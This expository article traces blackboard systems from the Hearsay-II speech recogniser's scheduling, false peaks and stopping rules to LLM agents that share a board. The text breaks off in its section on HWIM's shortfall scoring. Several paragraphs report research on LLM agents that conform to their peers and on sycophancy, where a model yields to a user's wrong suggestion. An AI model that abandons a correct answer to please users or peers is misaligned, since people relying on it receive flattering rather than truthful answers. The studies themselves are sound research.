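# Blackboard Control Failures and Premature Consensus Among LLM Agents

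## What a blackboard system is, and what it means for LLM agents to share one

In a blackboard system, independent specialist programs work on one problem by reading from and writing to a shared workspace called the blackboard. The specialists never call one another. A separate component chooses which specialist contributes next, and a stopping rule determines when the system stops and reports an answer. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the first such system in the 1970s to recognise speech.

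Since 2025, several groups have built systems in which agents based on large language models (LLMs) share the same kind of board. An LLM agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running code or writing a message, receives the result, and chooses again. Agents that read the same board can agree on a wrong answer and stop there.

### Specialists around a board

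Corkill's 1991 article *Blackboard Systems* explains the design with an analogy. Human specialists sit next to a large blackboard that holds a problem and some initial data. When a specialist sees enough to contribute, they add to the board, which may give a colleague something to work on. They continue until they have solved the problem.

Suppose three specialists are trying to work out a three-word message from a noisy recording. One knows the sounds of speech, another the vocabulary, and the third the grammar. The sound specialist writes the syllables on the board. The vocabulary specialist can't determine from them whether the first word is "till" or "tell", or whether the last is "rings" or "brings", and so writes up all four. The grammar specialist then has four phrases to consider, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings". The ambiguous message comes from *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding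 System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980), which describes the Carnegie Mellon recogniser. Each word or phrase on the board is a hypothesis, a partial or complete candidate answer. Each hypothesis has a credibility rating, a number that estimates how well the evidence supports it.

Two specialists may want to write on the blackboard at once. Corkill notes that having only one piece of chalk would resolve the conflict, but would favour the fastest specialist over the most appropriate one. So the group needs a manager. The manager knows no phonetics or grammar, because otherwise replacing a specialist would mean retraining the manager too. Each specialist therefore estimates what it would contribute, how good the contribution would be, and how much work it would take, and the manager chooses from these estimates.

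In the software, each specialist is a knowledge source, an independent program that acts when the board shows something it can use. The manager is the scheduler, which chooses the waiting contribution that runs next. LLM systems often call it the control unit. One cycle goes like this:

1. A knowledge source finishes its work and changes the board, for example by adding the word "brings".
2. The system looks up which knowledge sources respond to that kind of change and puts them on a waiting list, with their estimates.
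3. The scheduler ranks the whole list, including contributions left over from earlier cycles.
4. The top contribution runs and changes the board, and the cycle begins again.

The September 1976 version of the speech recogniser Hearsay-II had thirteen knowledge sources. Most of them dealt with sounds, words and phrases, but two had other jobs. RPOL rated every new or altered hypothesis from 0 to 100. STOP ended the run when the board held a complete sentence with a high enough rating or the system had used up its resources.

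Those ratings measured how well a hypothesis fit the recorded sound. A hypothesis also gained credibility from other hypotheses that supported it, as long as the whole cluster was consistent with the acoustic data. Erman and colleagues note that one requirement for such a method to work is that the correct interpretation receive the highest rating of all those the system generates. If the rating procedure doesn't meet that requirement, the system can follow its own stopping rule and still settle on the wrong sentence.

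*The First Workshop on Blackboard Systems*, by Dodhiawala, Jagannathan and colleagues, reports that participants in the 1987 workshop agreed that a blackboard system has a board, knowledge sources and a mechanism that uses knowledge to select the next source. Corkill likewise excludes programs that merely communicate through a global database. Some systems now called blackboards would not meet this definition. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes LLM agents that read and write a common document as the blackboard architecture "in modern dress", and then lists its problems. A change to the document doesn't trigger anything, so agents have to keep checking it, which takes a model call each time. There is also no record of who is responsible for what, so two agents may do the same job. Hunt and colleagues are presenting their own company's alternative, but both criticisms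 are fair for a board without a scheduler.

### From Hearsay-II to LLM agents

Hearsay-II was developed between 1971 and 1976, according to Nii (1986) in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, it interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences correctly. Many systems followed, and the second half of Nii's survey, *Blackboard Application Systems, Blackboard Systems and a Knowledge Engineering Perspective*, divides them into application systems, built for one problem, and skeletal systems, which provide the machinery and leave the user to supply the knowledge. Few blackboard systems were in everyday use. Corkill (1991) gives the example of a program that advised the operators of a phosphorus furnace, and reports two explanations for the limited use from Lee Erman, one of Hearsay-II's designers: the benefits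 appear only on complex problems, and a team that has used a blackboard to understand its problem can often rebuild the program without one. The design returned in 2025. In July, Han and Zhang (2025) presented LbMAS, which they call the first blackboard-based LLM multi-agent system, in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*. By October, *Terrarium* (2025) had introduced a test bed for studying the safety and security of agents that post messages to blackboards.

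### Requests, transcripts and shared solutions

LLM agents can share a board in quite different ways, and the differences decide whether false agreement is even possible.

Agents can use a blackboard to ask each other for help. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this to answer questions whose data lie somewhere in a collection of files too large for one model to read. The system splits the files into clusters and assigns each cluster to a helper agent, which studies some of its files in advance. When the main agent needs data, it posts a request on the board without addressing it to a particular helper. Each helper decides whether it can answer, and an additional helper searches the web. The main agent can use or ignore the replies. It has at most ten actions and finishes by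 writing a program that computes the answer. On three benchmarks, the system raised end-to-end success by 13 to 57 percent relative to the best alternative.

The helpers post their replies to a separate response board that only the main agent reads. Salemi and colleagues explain in a footnote that they did this to keep the helpers from influencing one another. Helpers in such a system cannot persuade one another, so a wrong final answer is one agent's mistake.

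In multi-agent debate, the shared text is a transcript. Several LLM agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran a typical version in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), using small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ten copies of one model answered a mathematics or science question. In each of two further rounds, every copy read the answers and abridged reasoning of the other nine before answering again, and a plurality vote picked the team's answer. Because each agent gives its own answer in every round, an experimenter can see which agents changed their answers, and in which direction.

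Agents can also all edit one evolving solution. The image-captioning system in *Towards Faithful Sentimental Image Captioning via Evidence-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) keeps its inputs fixed on the board, while the agents update the evidence, drafts and feedback at every iteration. LbMAS also puts all its agents' work on a shared board. In this arrangement, an agent may never form its own view before reading what others have written. The next agent works from any false statement in the draft, and the statement can survive to the end without any agent changing its answer.

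*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a borderline case of a blackboard system. Two or four coding agents shared a log of findings, failed attempts and files, with no agent in charge. Agents could add to the log but not alter it, and each submitted its own complete solution. Mao and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on ten long command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Pairs of agents were more accurate than every alternative tried. Groups of four were faster than pairs but 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate. Mao and colleagues attribute the drop to reuse, because each agent built less of its solution itself and a defect in one shared part could end up in several submissions. Ten tasks, run three times each, are too few to establish the size of that effect, but reuse is one way agents can arrive at the same error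 without persuading one another.

The focus here is on agents that share a solution, because this arrangement is closest to the classical blackboard. Most experiments on how agents mislead one another use debate instead. Their results may not fully apply to a shared draft, because debating agents start with separate answers, which agents sharing a draft may not have.

### Kinds of bad agreement

Premature consensus is agreement, right or wrong, that agents reach before examining the available evidence and alternatives. False consensus is agreement on a wrong answer. Conformity means changing one's answer because others hold a different one, without new evidence. Sycophancy is a model's trained tendency to agree with whoever it is addressing, and it is one source of conformity among agents.

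A task from Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, shows how these come apart. Four agents must choose between West City, East Town and North Hill. All four know that the city, across a bridge, has hotels stocked with supplies, that the town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that the hill has only a school without privacy and a mudslide across its walking trails. Each agent also holds one fact that the others lack:

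- the river is just below the bridge;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel;
- a massive fire blocks the truck.

Together these rule out the bridge and the tunnel. The right answer is the hill, which also has a driveway.

Suppose that all four agents write "West City" based on the facts they share, and stop. Their consensus is premature and false, but none of them has conformed, because none has changed its answer. If they had all picked North Hill on a hunch, their consensus would have been premature but correct. The agent that knows about the dam would be conforming if it first wrote "North Hill", then switched after seeing three votes for West City, although no one had offered a new fact. The cause may be sycophancy, if training has made the model agreeable, or uncertainty, if the model takes three contrary votes as a sign that it overlooked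 something. An agent that switches from West City to North Hill after reading about the dam is responding to evidence, not conforming. If four agents pooled every fact and still misjudged them, their consensus would be false but not premature.

Across 65 tasks of this type and 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time when the facts were spread among them. Single agents that had all the facts scored 80.7 percent. Li and colleagues found that agents could use a fact once another agent had disclosed it, but that they failed to ask what the others might know and converged on what everybody had already read. On three of the tasks, human groups were correct 38.5 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 23.3 percent for GPT-4.1, but they too fell well short of individuals with full information.

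Researchers disagree about whether conformity and sycophancy deserve separate names. Under the popular definition of sycophancy, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, a model favors answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, extend the term to debates, where an agent aligns with other agents and puts harmony ahead of its assigned job. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that conformity is "scaled sycophancy", amplified by the group.

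The best evidence for treating agreeableness and doubt as separate causes of switching comes from Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*. They put each question to a model 50 or 100 times to see whether its answers varied, then had a user suggest an additional, wrong option and counted how often the model switched. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched in 7 percent of cases where its answers had never varied and in 77 percent of cases where they had. For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 5.5 and 21.9 percent. Trained agreeableness alone would not produce such a gap. On medical diagnosis the gap was smaller. Averaged over seven models, the switching rate was 29 percent where answers had never varied and 40 percent where they had, so a good deal of yielding happened without measurable doubt. The pressure in these tests came from a user, and pressure from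 peers may have different effects. The distinction still matters in practice because training a model to be less agreeable would not stop the switching that comes from doubt.

### What the older systems might predict

Hearsay-II's scheduler took account of the best hypotheses so far when setting priorities, so it could direct further work toward a false peak, a hypothesis that was highly rated but wrong. This failure looks related to false consensus, since LLM agents might similarly focus their work on a wrong draft on a shared board.

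The parallel may not hold. A knowledge source that turned syllables into words produced no interpretation of the whole sentence, so it had none to change under pressure. The knowledge sources were also different programs with different knowledge, whereas the agents sharing an LLM board may all be copies of one model, with the same blind spots. STOP relied on a rating based on the recorded sound, whereas Han and Zhang describe rounds that repeat until the agents reach a consensus, which makes agreement part of the stopping rule. *Consilience* (2026), drawing on studies of human groups, identifies one of a group's tasks as judging when a consensus has enough support to justify ending the discussion. Do the control failures of the older systems predict false consensus among LLM agents? If agreement is not a reliable reason to end the work, what should make the agents stop?

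## How the Hearsay-II scheduler chose its next step and got stuck on false peaks

The Hearsay-II scheduler often had more than 200 tasks waiting. A single phrase on the board could lead to several hundred guesses at a neighbouring word, of which perhaps twenty survived a check against the recording. Two of the system's designers, Erman and Lesser, give these figures in *Hearsay-II* (1978), a tutorial and retrospective. Each task that ran could trigger more, so the system could not run them all, and the scheduler had to estimate each task's value before running it.

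*Focus of Attention in a Distributed-Logic Speech Understanding System* (Hayes-Roth and Lesser, 1976) defines the focus of attention problem as how to reach a low error rate with as few executions as possible. *Focus of Attention in the Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System* (Hayes-Roth and Lesser, 1977) tested their scheduling method, which favoured work on the best hypotheses found so far. This saved a good deal of effort, but it could also commit the system to a wrong interpretation.

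The Hearsay-II scheduler contained almost no knowledge of speech. Other speech systems of the period had a central module with built-in rules about which specialist to call and when, an approach Hayes-Roth and Lesser rejected because it would have made specialists hard to add, remove or change. Their scheduler instead used two descriptions attached to each waiting contribution. The stimulus frame listed the hypotheses that had triggered the contribution. The response frame forecast the new hypothesis's level (syllable, word or phrase), the stretch of recording it would cover, and its likely credibility. The forecast was rough because the actual result was unknown until the specialist ran.

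### The five principles

Hayes-Roth and Lesser compare the scheduler's task to managing a search for oil. Geologists, seismologists and drilling teams all cost money and all make mistakes, and some can't start until others have finished. Hayes-Roth and Lesser give five principles for spending the money:

- **Competition:** choose the best of several alternatives first. If a seismologist has already established whether a site has oil, there is no need to pay a geologist to answer the same question.
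- **Validity:** favour work that starts from more credible data.
- **Significance:** do the most important work first. Prospectors should file a claim to the land before they drill. In speech, recognising a word from a series of sounds comes before analysing how those sounds altered one another.
- **Efficiency:** favour specialists who are reliable and cheap.
- **Goal satisfaction:** favour work that also meets a stated goal. If the managers want to know the depth of the water at a site, they should prefer specialists who would find this out in the course of their ordinary work.

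The goal satisfaction principle gave knowledge sources some influence over the scheduler. A knowledge source could post a goal on the board, such as finding more candidate words between two points in the recording. The scheduler then raised the priority of contributions likely to meet that goal, with a smaller increase for those that would only bring it closer.

None of the five principles directly rewards a contribution for telling two rival hypotheses apart. Erman and Lesser give the example of a specialist that could distinguish the acoustically similar words "sit" and "split", and report that Hearsay-II never did this. They also mention that Hayes-Roth separately proposed that the priority calculation include "diagnosticity", which measures how much contradictory evidence a contribution could resolve. Without it, a scheduler can let a wrong hypothesis rise to the top of the board before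 any specialist has run a test that might expose it.

### Scoring a waiting contribution

To apply the principles, the scheduler needed a measure of how well the system understood each part of the recording. Hayes-Roth and Lesser first assign every hypothesis h a value, V(h), which increases with its level, duration and credibility rating. A phrase has a higher value than a word with the same rating, and a long phrase has a higher value than a short one. A complete sentence that covers the whole recording and has a perfect rating has the highest possible value.

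The state function S(t) is then the value of the best hypothesis at time t:

S(t) = the highest V(h) among all hypotheses that cover time t

Hayes-Roth and Lesser suggest picturing S(t) as a surface whose height shows how far the system has solved each part of the problem. A contribution that would raise the surface is progress, while one that would produce a hypothesis below it is probably unnecessary because a better hypothesis already covers that part.

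The implicit goal, I(t), is roughly the inverse of S(t). It is high where the system has made little sense of the recording and low where the system's interpretation is good, so it directs some effort towards neglected parts. Hayes-Roth and Lesser suggested giving it only a weak influence at first, because nobody yet knew whether it was better to work near the highest peaks or spread the work evenly.

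The scheduler ran the contribution with the highest desirability. A simple sum shows how the parts combine:

D = E + w × (E / L) + G + I

- D is the desirability of the contribution.
- E is the expected value of its result. This depends on the reliability of the knowledge source and on the expected level, duration and credibility of the new hypothesis.
- L is the lowest value of S(t) in the stretch that the result would cover.
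- G is the credit for meeting posted goals. It increases with the chance of meeting a goal and with the goal's importance.
- I is the implicit goal for that stretch.
- w sets the weight of the comparison between the expected result and what the board already holds.

This sum is a simplification. The 1976 design requires only that desirability increase with each of these quantities.

Suppose a recording begins with the words "tell Bob", but the best hypothesis for that stretch is the wrong phrase "till Bob", with a value of 70. Everywhere else, S(t) is 35. Let w be 50, assume that nobody has posted a goal, and ignore the small starting value of I(t). All numbers in this example are invented.

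| Waiting contribution | E | L | E / L | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extend "till Bob" with a third word | 77 | 35 | 2.2 | 187 |
| Work on a later part of the recording | 70 | 35 | 2.0 | 170 |
| Build the phrase "tell Bob" | 56 | 70 | 0.8 | 96 |

The correct phrase, "tell Bob", ranks last, partly because its expected value is the lowest of the three contributions but mostly because of the ratio. Extending "till Bob" would cover a stretch that the system has barely interpreted, so the scheduler compares the extension's expected value with 35. "Tell Bob" covers only a stretch that already has an interpretation, so the scheduler compares its expected value with 70, the value of that incorrect interpretation.

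### How a wrong hypothesis attracts more work

Hayes-Roth and Lesser warn that a search can get trapped on "false peaks", and they use the term "cognitive fixedness" for a failure to abandon unproductive paths.

A false peak can strengthen itself. Because "till Bob" has a high value, the scheduler runs the contributions that would extend it. If one of them finds a third word that fits reasonably well, S(t) rises across all three words, because length counts towards a phrase's value. The correct phrase, "tell Bob", is then measured against an even higher S(t), and it has had no chance to gain value because the system has done no further work on it.

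The error persists because the scheduler sends work elsewhere. The knowledge source that identified "tell" has not changed its output, and its hypothesis is still on the board, so no specialist has to persuade another for the error to continue. Similarly, a control unit that kept assigning LLM agents to the leading draft could produce the same result without any conformity among them. Training the agents to resist social pressure would not remove that problem.

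Some implementation details made false peaks harder to detect or correct. In the 1976 design, the credibility of a stimulus frame was the highest rating of any hypothesis in it, so a contribution that combined one strong word with one weak word would start with the credibility of the strong word.

The scheduler also had limited information about how hypotheses depended on one another. Erman and Lesser describe phrases in the January 1976 version that were built from words ranging from fully verified to not verified at all. One waiting contribution might check an unverified word while another extended the phrase to the left. The scheduler could not easily determine that both concerned the same phrase, or how much each would affect the phrase's credibility. It could therefore run the extension before the check, even when the whole phrase depended on the unverified word. Tracing the connections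 once was feasible, but updating them took most of the computation, because each change to the board could alter the importance of many waiting contributions.

The September 1976 version used simpler structures, but it never revised a hypothesis's credibility when the surrounding evidence changed. It created new hypotheses instead and never deleted old ones. S(t), the value of the best hypothesis, could therefore rise but not fall. Evidence against "till Bob" would not lower the peak, so the system could escape it only by building a better hypothesis for the same stretch of speech.

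The method had some built-in protection. Erman and colleagues explain that when several hypotheses had similar ratings, contributions that extended them usually had similar priorities too. The scheduler therefore worked on all of them, delaying the choice until more information was available. When one hypothesis led by a wide margin, the search narrowed. This works well if such a leader is usually right, but it offers no protection against a wrong hypothesis rated much higher than its rivals.

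Broader search also did not fully make up for greater ambiguity. Erman and colleagues tested 34 utterances with different vocabularies and grammars. The system misinterpreted 5.9 percent of them in the easiest condition and 20.6 percent in the hardest, where the utterances it got right took 3.4 times as long to process.

### The remedy for stagnation

Hayes-Roth and Lesser looked for stagnation, a period in which the best hypothesis does not improve, rather than trying to identify a false peak from its content. If S(t) failed to rise for a specified time in some part of the recording, the scheduler increased I(t) there, so that contributions that had seemed marginal could become desirable enough to run. If one of them raised S(t), the scheduler returned I(t) to its ordinary level. If S(t) continued to stagnate, the scheduler increased I(t) again.

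The 1976 design does not set the size of each increase. As long as the increases do not shrink, the accumulated bonus will eventually exceed any fixed difference in priority.

In the example, building "tell Bob" starts with a desirability of 96, against 170 for work on later parts of the recording. Suppose each increase in I(t) raises the first figure by 20, another invented number. The system tries to extend "till Bob" and fails, then continues with other work while the opening stagnates. After three increases, the figure is 156, which is still too low. After the fourth it is 176, and building "tell Bob" ranks above the work elsewhere.

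The bonus applies to a stretch of the recording rather than to one phrase, so any remaining attempts to extend "till Bob" would also benefit and would stay ahead of "tell Bob". Hayes-Roth and Lesser intended the scheduler to keep preferring work on the best hypothesis while giving its rivals more of a chance than before. In practice, work on a rival might have to wait until the most promising extensions of the false peak had run and failed.

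The remedy takes effect only when S(t) stops rising. While a wrong phrase keeps gaining value from plausible neighbouring words, the scheduler treats the growth as progress and does not intervene. A similar rule on an LLM blackboard would have the same weakness if a draft's rating rose whenever another agent approved or polished it, because the rating could keep rising without any agent examining an alternative.

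If "till Bob" grows into a complete but wrong sentence, that sentence is longer than anything else on the board, so S(t) rises across the recording, which resets I(t). "Tell Bob" loses any bonus it had built up and now competes with a higher-valued hypothesis. The STOP knowledge source then determines whether the complete sentence is good enough to end the run.

#### Adding new candidates

Raising I(t) can only promote contributions that are already waiting, so it doesn't help if the correct word never reached the blackboard. Hearsay-II therefore had other responses to stagnation.

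Erman and Lesser describe two knowledge sources that controlled how many hypotheses others produced. Both reacted when no waiting contribution had a high enough priority, or when the overall measures of progress had not improved over the last several executions. WORD-CTL could ask for more candidate words, and WORD-SEQ-CTL could ask for new word sequences from which to restart the search. The system got these sequences by breaking up ones already on the board or by bringing back ones it had discarded for their low ratings. This is a stronger response than raising I(t) because it can reverse an earlier decision to leave a hypothesis out.

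Hayes-Roth and Lesser also had the system lower its standards for accepting a match during a run. At the start, knowledge sources needed a fairly good match before they would produce a hypothesis. When the waiting contributions were no longer desirable enough, the system found poorly understood stretches of the utterance next to well understood ones and accepted weaker matches there. Hayes-Roth and Lesser hoped the new hypotheses would connect with the reliable ones beside them. This could recover an indistinct word next to a correct peak, but it could also admit the weak match needed to extend a false one.

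### Searching deeply or broadly

How easily a system gets stuck depends on how many alternatives it keeps developing. A depth-first search follows one line as far as it will go before turning to another, while a breadth-first search develops several together. Hayes-Roth and Lesser could move between these strategies by changing the weights in the desirability calculation. In 1976 they considered depth-first search suitable for knowledge sources that make few errors, because the system can then rely on each word and on whatever follows from it. Breadth-first search suits knowledge sources that can draw on evidence from many parts of the blackboard.

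The competition principle also narrows the search, because it holds back work that a better result appears to have made unnecessary. A wrong leading hypothesis therefore does more damage when it can hold back its rivals more widely.

A comparison with HARPY, another recogniser built at Carnegie Mellon, suggests that a broader search helped. HARPY compiled its knowledge into a single network, so searching it took little computation. Erman and colleagues report that on the same test data, HARPY misinterpreted 5 percent of sentences and Hearsay-II 9 percent. HARPY also used about a third as much computation. They attribute HARPY's accuracy partly to its ability to keep pursuing an interpretation that contained several poorly rated segments. Hearsay-II's search took more computation, so it had to give up on an interpretation sooner and was more likely to abandon the correct one.

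They name two other causes. HARPY had a better model of how sounds change where words meet, and its developers had spent more time debugging and tuning it. The comparison therefore cannot establish how much of the difference came from broader search. It does show that Hearsay-II narrowed its search early because each step took a lot of computation.

### Testing the scheduler

Erman and colleagues report that in the test by Hayes-Roth and Lesser, choosing contributions by priority lowered the error rate from 48 percent to 29 percent and cut processing time by more than half. Without scheduling, the system ran every waiting precondition, the part of a knowledge source that checks whether it has anything to work on. It then ran every resulting contribution and repeated the cycle.

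These figures are the proportions of sentences with at least one mistake, not word error rates. A sentence with one wrong word counted the same as one the system missed entirely.

A separate experiment compared two search strategies. Hearsay-II's usual island-driven strategy started with the most credible groups of words anywhere in the recording and worked outwards, while the alternative started with the first word and worked from left to right. Erman and colleagues report sentence error rates of 33 percent for the island-driven strategy and 53 percent for the left-to-right one. On sentences that both versions recognised correctly, the island-driven strategy took 70 percent as much processing time.

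A likely reason is that the left-to-right search could not choose its starting point. If the opening word was indistinct, the search had to build on a poor guess even when later words were much clearer. But the left-to-right search also started from single words, whereas the September 1976 version of Hearsay-II normally started from short word sequences, which had more reliable ratings. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from those more reliable ratings.

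Erman and colleagues warn that their experiments used different vocabularies, grammars, test sentences and versions of the system. The two figures within each test can be compared, but the 29 percent from one test cannot be compared with the 33 percent from the other.

These experiments support the general policy of working on promising hypotheses first, but they offer much less evidence about false peaks. Neither compared the scheduler with and without the stagnation remedy, and neither separated sentences lost to a false peak from sentences whose correct words never reached the board. The policy could have improved the average result and still caused some of the remaining errors.

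### Where selective scheduling did harm

Early versions of Hearsay-II applied selective scheduling at every level, from short segments of sound up to phrases. As soon as one level produced an interesting hypothesis, knowledge sources at the levels above and below could work on it. Erman and colleagues found this "ineffective and harmful" at the lower levels because the credibility ratings there weren't accurate enough to guide the search.

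In their figures for individual words, the initial candidates included only about 75 percent of the words actually spoken. When the correct word was among them, it ranked about 4.5 on average, against some 20 incorrect words for the same part of the recording. Erman and Lesser give a better average rank of about three, with between five and 25 competing words. At either average rank, a scheduler that concentrated on the top candidate would often have started from the wrong word and passed the mistake up to the phrase level, where further work could turn it into a false peak.

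The September 1976 version of Hearsay-II completed the early work in a fixed order. It identified all the sound segments, then all the syllables, then a selection of words, and only then began to search selectively. The system had to examine everything at the lower levels anyway, so using a scheduler to rank that work added computation without any benefit.

The new version also checked words against one another before relying on them. A knowledge source called WORD-SEQ took the highest-rated words and looked for neighbours that fitted both the sound and the grammar. A match was useful evidence because the two words came from different stretches of sound, and a wrong word would rarely fit its neighbour by chance. Only about 1.7 percent of all ordered word pairs could occur in a legal sentence. WORD-SEQ normally produced three to ten sequences. Erman and colleagues report that word sequences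 were the first hypotheses with ratings reliable enough for selective search.

According to Erman and Lesser, the January 1976 version recognised 10 percent of sentences with a 250-word vocabulary, while the September version recognised 85 percent with a 1,000-word vocabulary and needed less computation. Selective scheduling at the lower levels cannot explain the whole difference, because the developers also replaced almost all the knowledge sources between versions. But the word rankings fit the designers' diagnosis that the scheduler was choosing among candidates before their ratings were reliable enough to support a choice.

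Erman and Lesser conclude that selective scheduling is justified only when a system has reliable starting points and either very many alternatives or alternatives that each take significant computation to evaluate. Hearsay-II met both requirements once it had reliable word sequences and began extending them into sentences. In the later version, maintaining the waiting list and calculating priorities took only 5 to 7 percent of a run. If the alternatives are few and take little computation to evaluate, a system can examine all of them and avoid the risk of concentrating on the wrong one.

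## How Hearsay-II and its rivals decided when to stop

When Hearsay-II produced a complete sentence, its STOP knowledge source used the sentence to eliminate weaker rivals, and the search then continued among those that remained. In one run that Erman and colleagues trace step by step, the search went on for thirteen more steps after the correct answer had appeared.

The system answered questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. In this run, the user wanted to narrow a list of articles by author and asked, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The recording lasted 2.25 seconds, or 225 of the system's time units.

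### From the first complete sentence to the last step

The initial scan of the recording put 90 words on the board. Only four were correct, and "any" and "Feigenbaum" were missing. The system built four starting sequences from these words. Two were correct: "are" at the beginning, rated 97, and "and Feldman" at the end, rated 90.

The system extended "are" first. The grammar allowed 292 words to follow it, and a comparison with the sound ruled out 277. The best of the remaining fifteen was "Reddy", another author's name, rated 85. The correct word, "any", was rated only 65. The wrong phrase "are Reddy" therefore entered the blackboard with a rating of 91, ahead of "are any" at 86. The scheduler then turned to the other end of the recording instead of extending either phrase right away. There, the system extended "and Feldman" to "by Feigenbaum and Feldman".

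At step 25, the knowledge source that joins words to phrases added "any" to the front of that phrase. The same "any" was the last word of "are any", so the knowledge source merged the two phrases into a complete, correct sentence with a rating of 85.

The system could not verify that the sentence was correct. Merged phrases tended to be more credible than their parts, but about one merger in five produced a wrong hypothesis with this grammar, and about two in three did with more complex grammars. "Are Reddy" also still had the higher rating. If the system could extend it to the end of the recording without losing more than six points, the resulting sentence would be rated at least as high as the correct one.

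STOP ran at step 26 and deactivated several dozen competing hypotheses. Over the next eleven steps, the system tried to extend the most promising survivors:

| Surviving phrase | Rating | Best next word found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| are Reddy | 91 | cited (60) |
| are Reddy cited | 80 | by (75) |
| are Reddy cited by | 80 | any (30) |
| are Hugh | 83 | Nagel (40) |
| are you | 83 | regularly (25) |

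The rating of the phrase "are Reddy" fell 11 points as soon as Hearsay-II added a third word. Two steps later the phrase had become "are Reddy cited by", and the only word the grammar allowed next matched the sound badly. The system also built "are Reddy or" and "are Reddy and", rated 79 and 78. At step 38, STOP ended the search and accepted "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman".

About a third of the numbered steps thus came after the system had found the right answer. All the extensions in those steps were attempts to build a rival sentence. None of them rechecked the leading sentence against the recording, so if it had been wrong, the system could have corrected the mistake only by finding a higher-rated one.

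### How STOP discarded rivals

For each partial phrase, STOP estimated whether any extension of it could beat the complete sentence. It combined the phrase's rating with the ratings of words on the board in the parts of the recording the phrase didn't cover. If even a favourable combination fell short, STOP dropped the phrase. Erman and colleagues refer readers to Mostow's 1977 paper, *A Halting Condition and Related Pruning Heuristic for Combinatorial Search*, for the details.

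The real procedure depended on how Hearsay-II calculated a phrase's rating from its words. A simple average weighted by duration is enough to show the idea, though it is only an illustration and not the formula the system used:

U = (r × d + b × (T − d)) / T

- U is the highest rating the phrase could reach as a complete sentence.
- r is the phrase's current rating.
- d is the time it covers.
- b is the best rating available in the rest of the recording.
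- T is the length of the whole recording.

"Are Reddy" had a rating of 91 and covered 52 of the 225 time units. If the best words elsewhere had ratings of 80, the phrase could reach (91 × 52 + 80 × 173) / 225, or 82.5, which is below 85, so STOP would drop it. If they had ratings of 84, the phrase could reach 85.6, and STOP would keep it. The cutoff is a rating of about 83.2 for the rest of the recording. The phrase's own high rating matters less than one might expect because more than three quarters of the sentence is still to come.

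The rating a sentence needed to end the run depended on its rivals. A complete sentence rated 60 would eliminate few of them, and the system would keep searching among the rest, while one rated 95 would eliminate nearly all of them and end the run quickly.

This works well when ratings are accurate, but it gives a false peak another advantage. If the complete sentence in the example had been wrong and rated 88, STOP would have dropped every phrase that could reach only 85.6, including any that would have grown into the correct sentence.

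STOP could also underestimate a rival, because b depended on which words had reached the board. "Feigenbaum" was not among the words from the initial scan. It appeared only when the system extended "and Feldman" backwards and checked which names fitted the sound, and it received a rating of 80. An estimate made before that point might have relied on weaker words for the same stretch of the recording. Erman and colleagues therefore describe the pruning as heuristic, since it removed phrases that were unlikely to win, some of which might have won. A similar rule for LLM agents would need a credible upper limit on how good an unfinished draft could become.

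### Running out of rivals or resources

A run could end in two ways. In the first, no partial phrase worth extending remained. This seldom happened until STOP and the rating program RPOL had pruned the rivals, because the grammar usually allowed so many next words that at least one would meet the minimum standard for a match. If the board then held several complete sentences, STOP chose the one with the highest rating. Erman and colleagues put the Feigenbaum run in this group, although their step-by-step record lists stagnation as the trigger for the final step.

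In the second, the system used up its allowance of time or memory. The developers set the allowance from the system's past performance on sentences of the same length, vocabulary and grammar. Longer sentences and harder grammars therefore got a larger allowance. The clarity of the recording had no effect, so a mumbled sentence would get the same allowance as a clearly spoken one of the same length, even though it would probably leave more alternatives to examine. The allowance also limited the stagnation remedy, since I(t) could keep rising only while the run lasted.

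A run could exhaust its resources without producing a complete sentence. STOP then selected several of the highest-rated phrases, favouring long ones that overlapped as little as possible in time. Another knowledge source, SEMANT, turned the recognised words into a database query, and it looked for the most consistent interpretation of these phrases. The system could then give a partial answer instead of treating its best incomplete phrase as a full sentence.

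A result is easier to trust when the search stops because no rival hypotheses remain, since there is then some reason to think that more searching would not produce a higher rating. Running out of time provides no such reason, and the correct sentence may have been a few steps away.

### Guaranteeing the best-rated answer

HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), a recogniser that Bolt Beranek and Newman built in the same research programme, could avoid the risk of stopping too soon. HWIM, too, extended promising phrases until they formed a sentence. Its developers tried several scheduling methods. One of them, shortfall density scoring, guaranteed that the first complete sentence would have the highest rating of any the system could construct. A search strategy with this property is called admissible, and it needs no separate decision about whether to continue after the first complete sentence.

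The method starts with a ceiling. After an initial scan for words, the system records the highest word rating at each point in the recording, whether or not that word fits into any sentence. The shortfall of a phrase is the distance between its own rating and this ceiling, added up over the time it covers. In simplified form:

shortfall = sum over the phrase's duration of (ceiling − rating)

No word can score above the ceiling, so adding a word to a phrase can increase its shortfall but cannot reduce it. If the scheduler always works on the phrase with the smallest shortfall, then when a complete sentence reaches the front of the queue, every other phrase has a shortfall at least as large. Adding words to those phrases cannot reduce their shortfalls. All complete sentences cover the same recording, so the one with the smallest shortfall also has the highest rating, and the system can stop.

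Shortfall alone makes the search slow, because short phrases have had little chance to lose points. A scheduler that used it would keep abandoning a nearly complete sentence to try out single words. The density version corrects for this by dividing by length:

shortfall density = shortfall / duration

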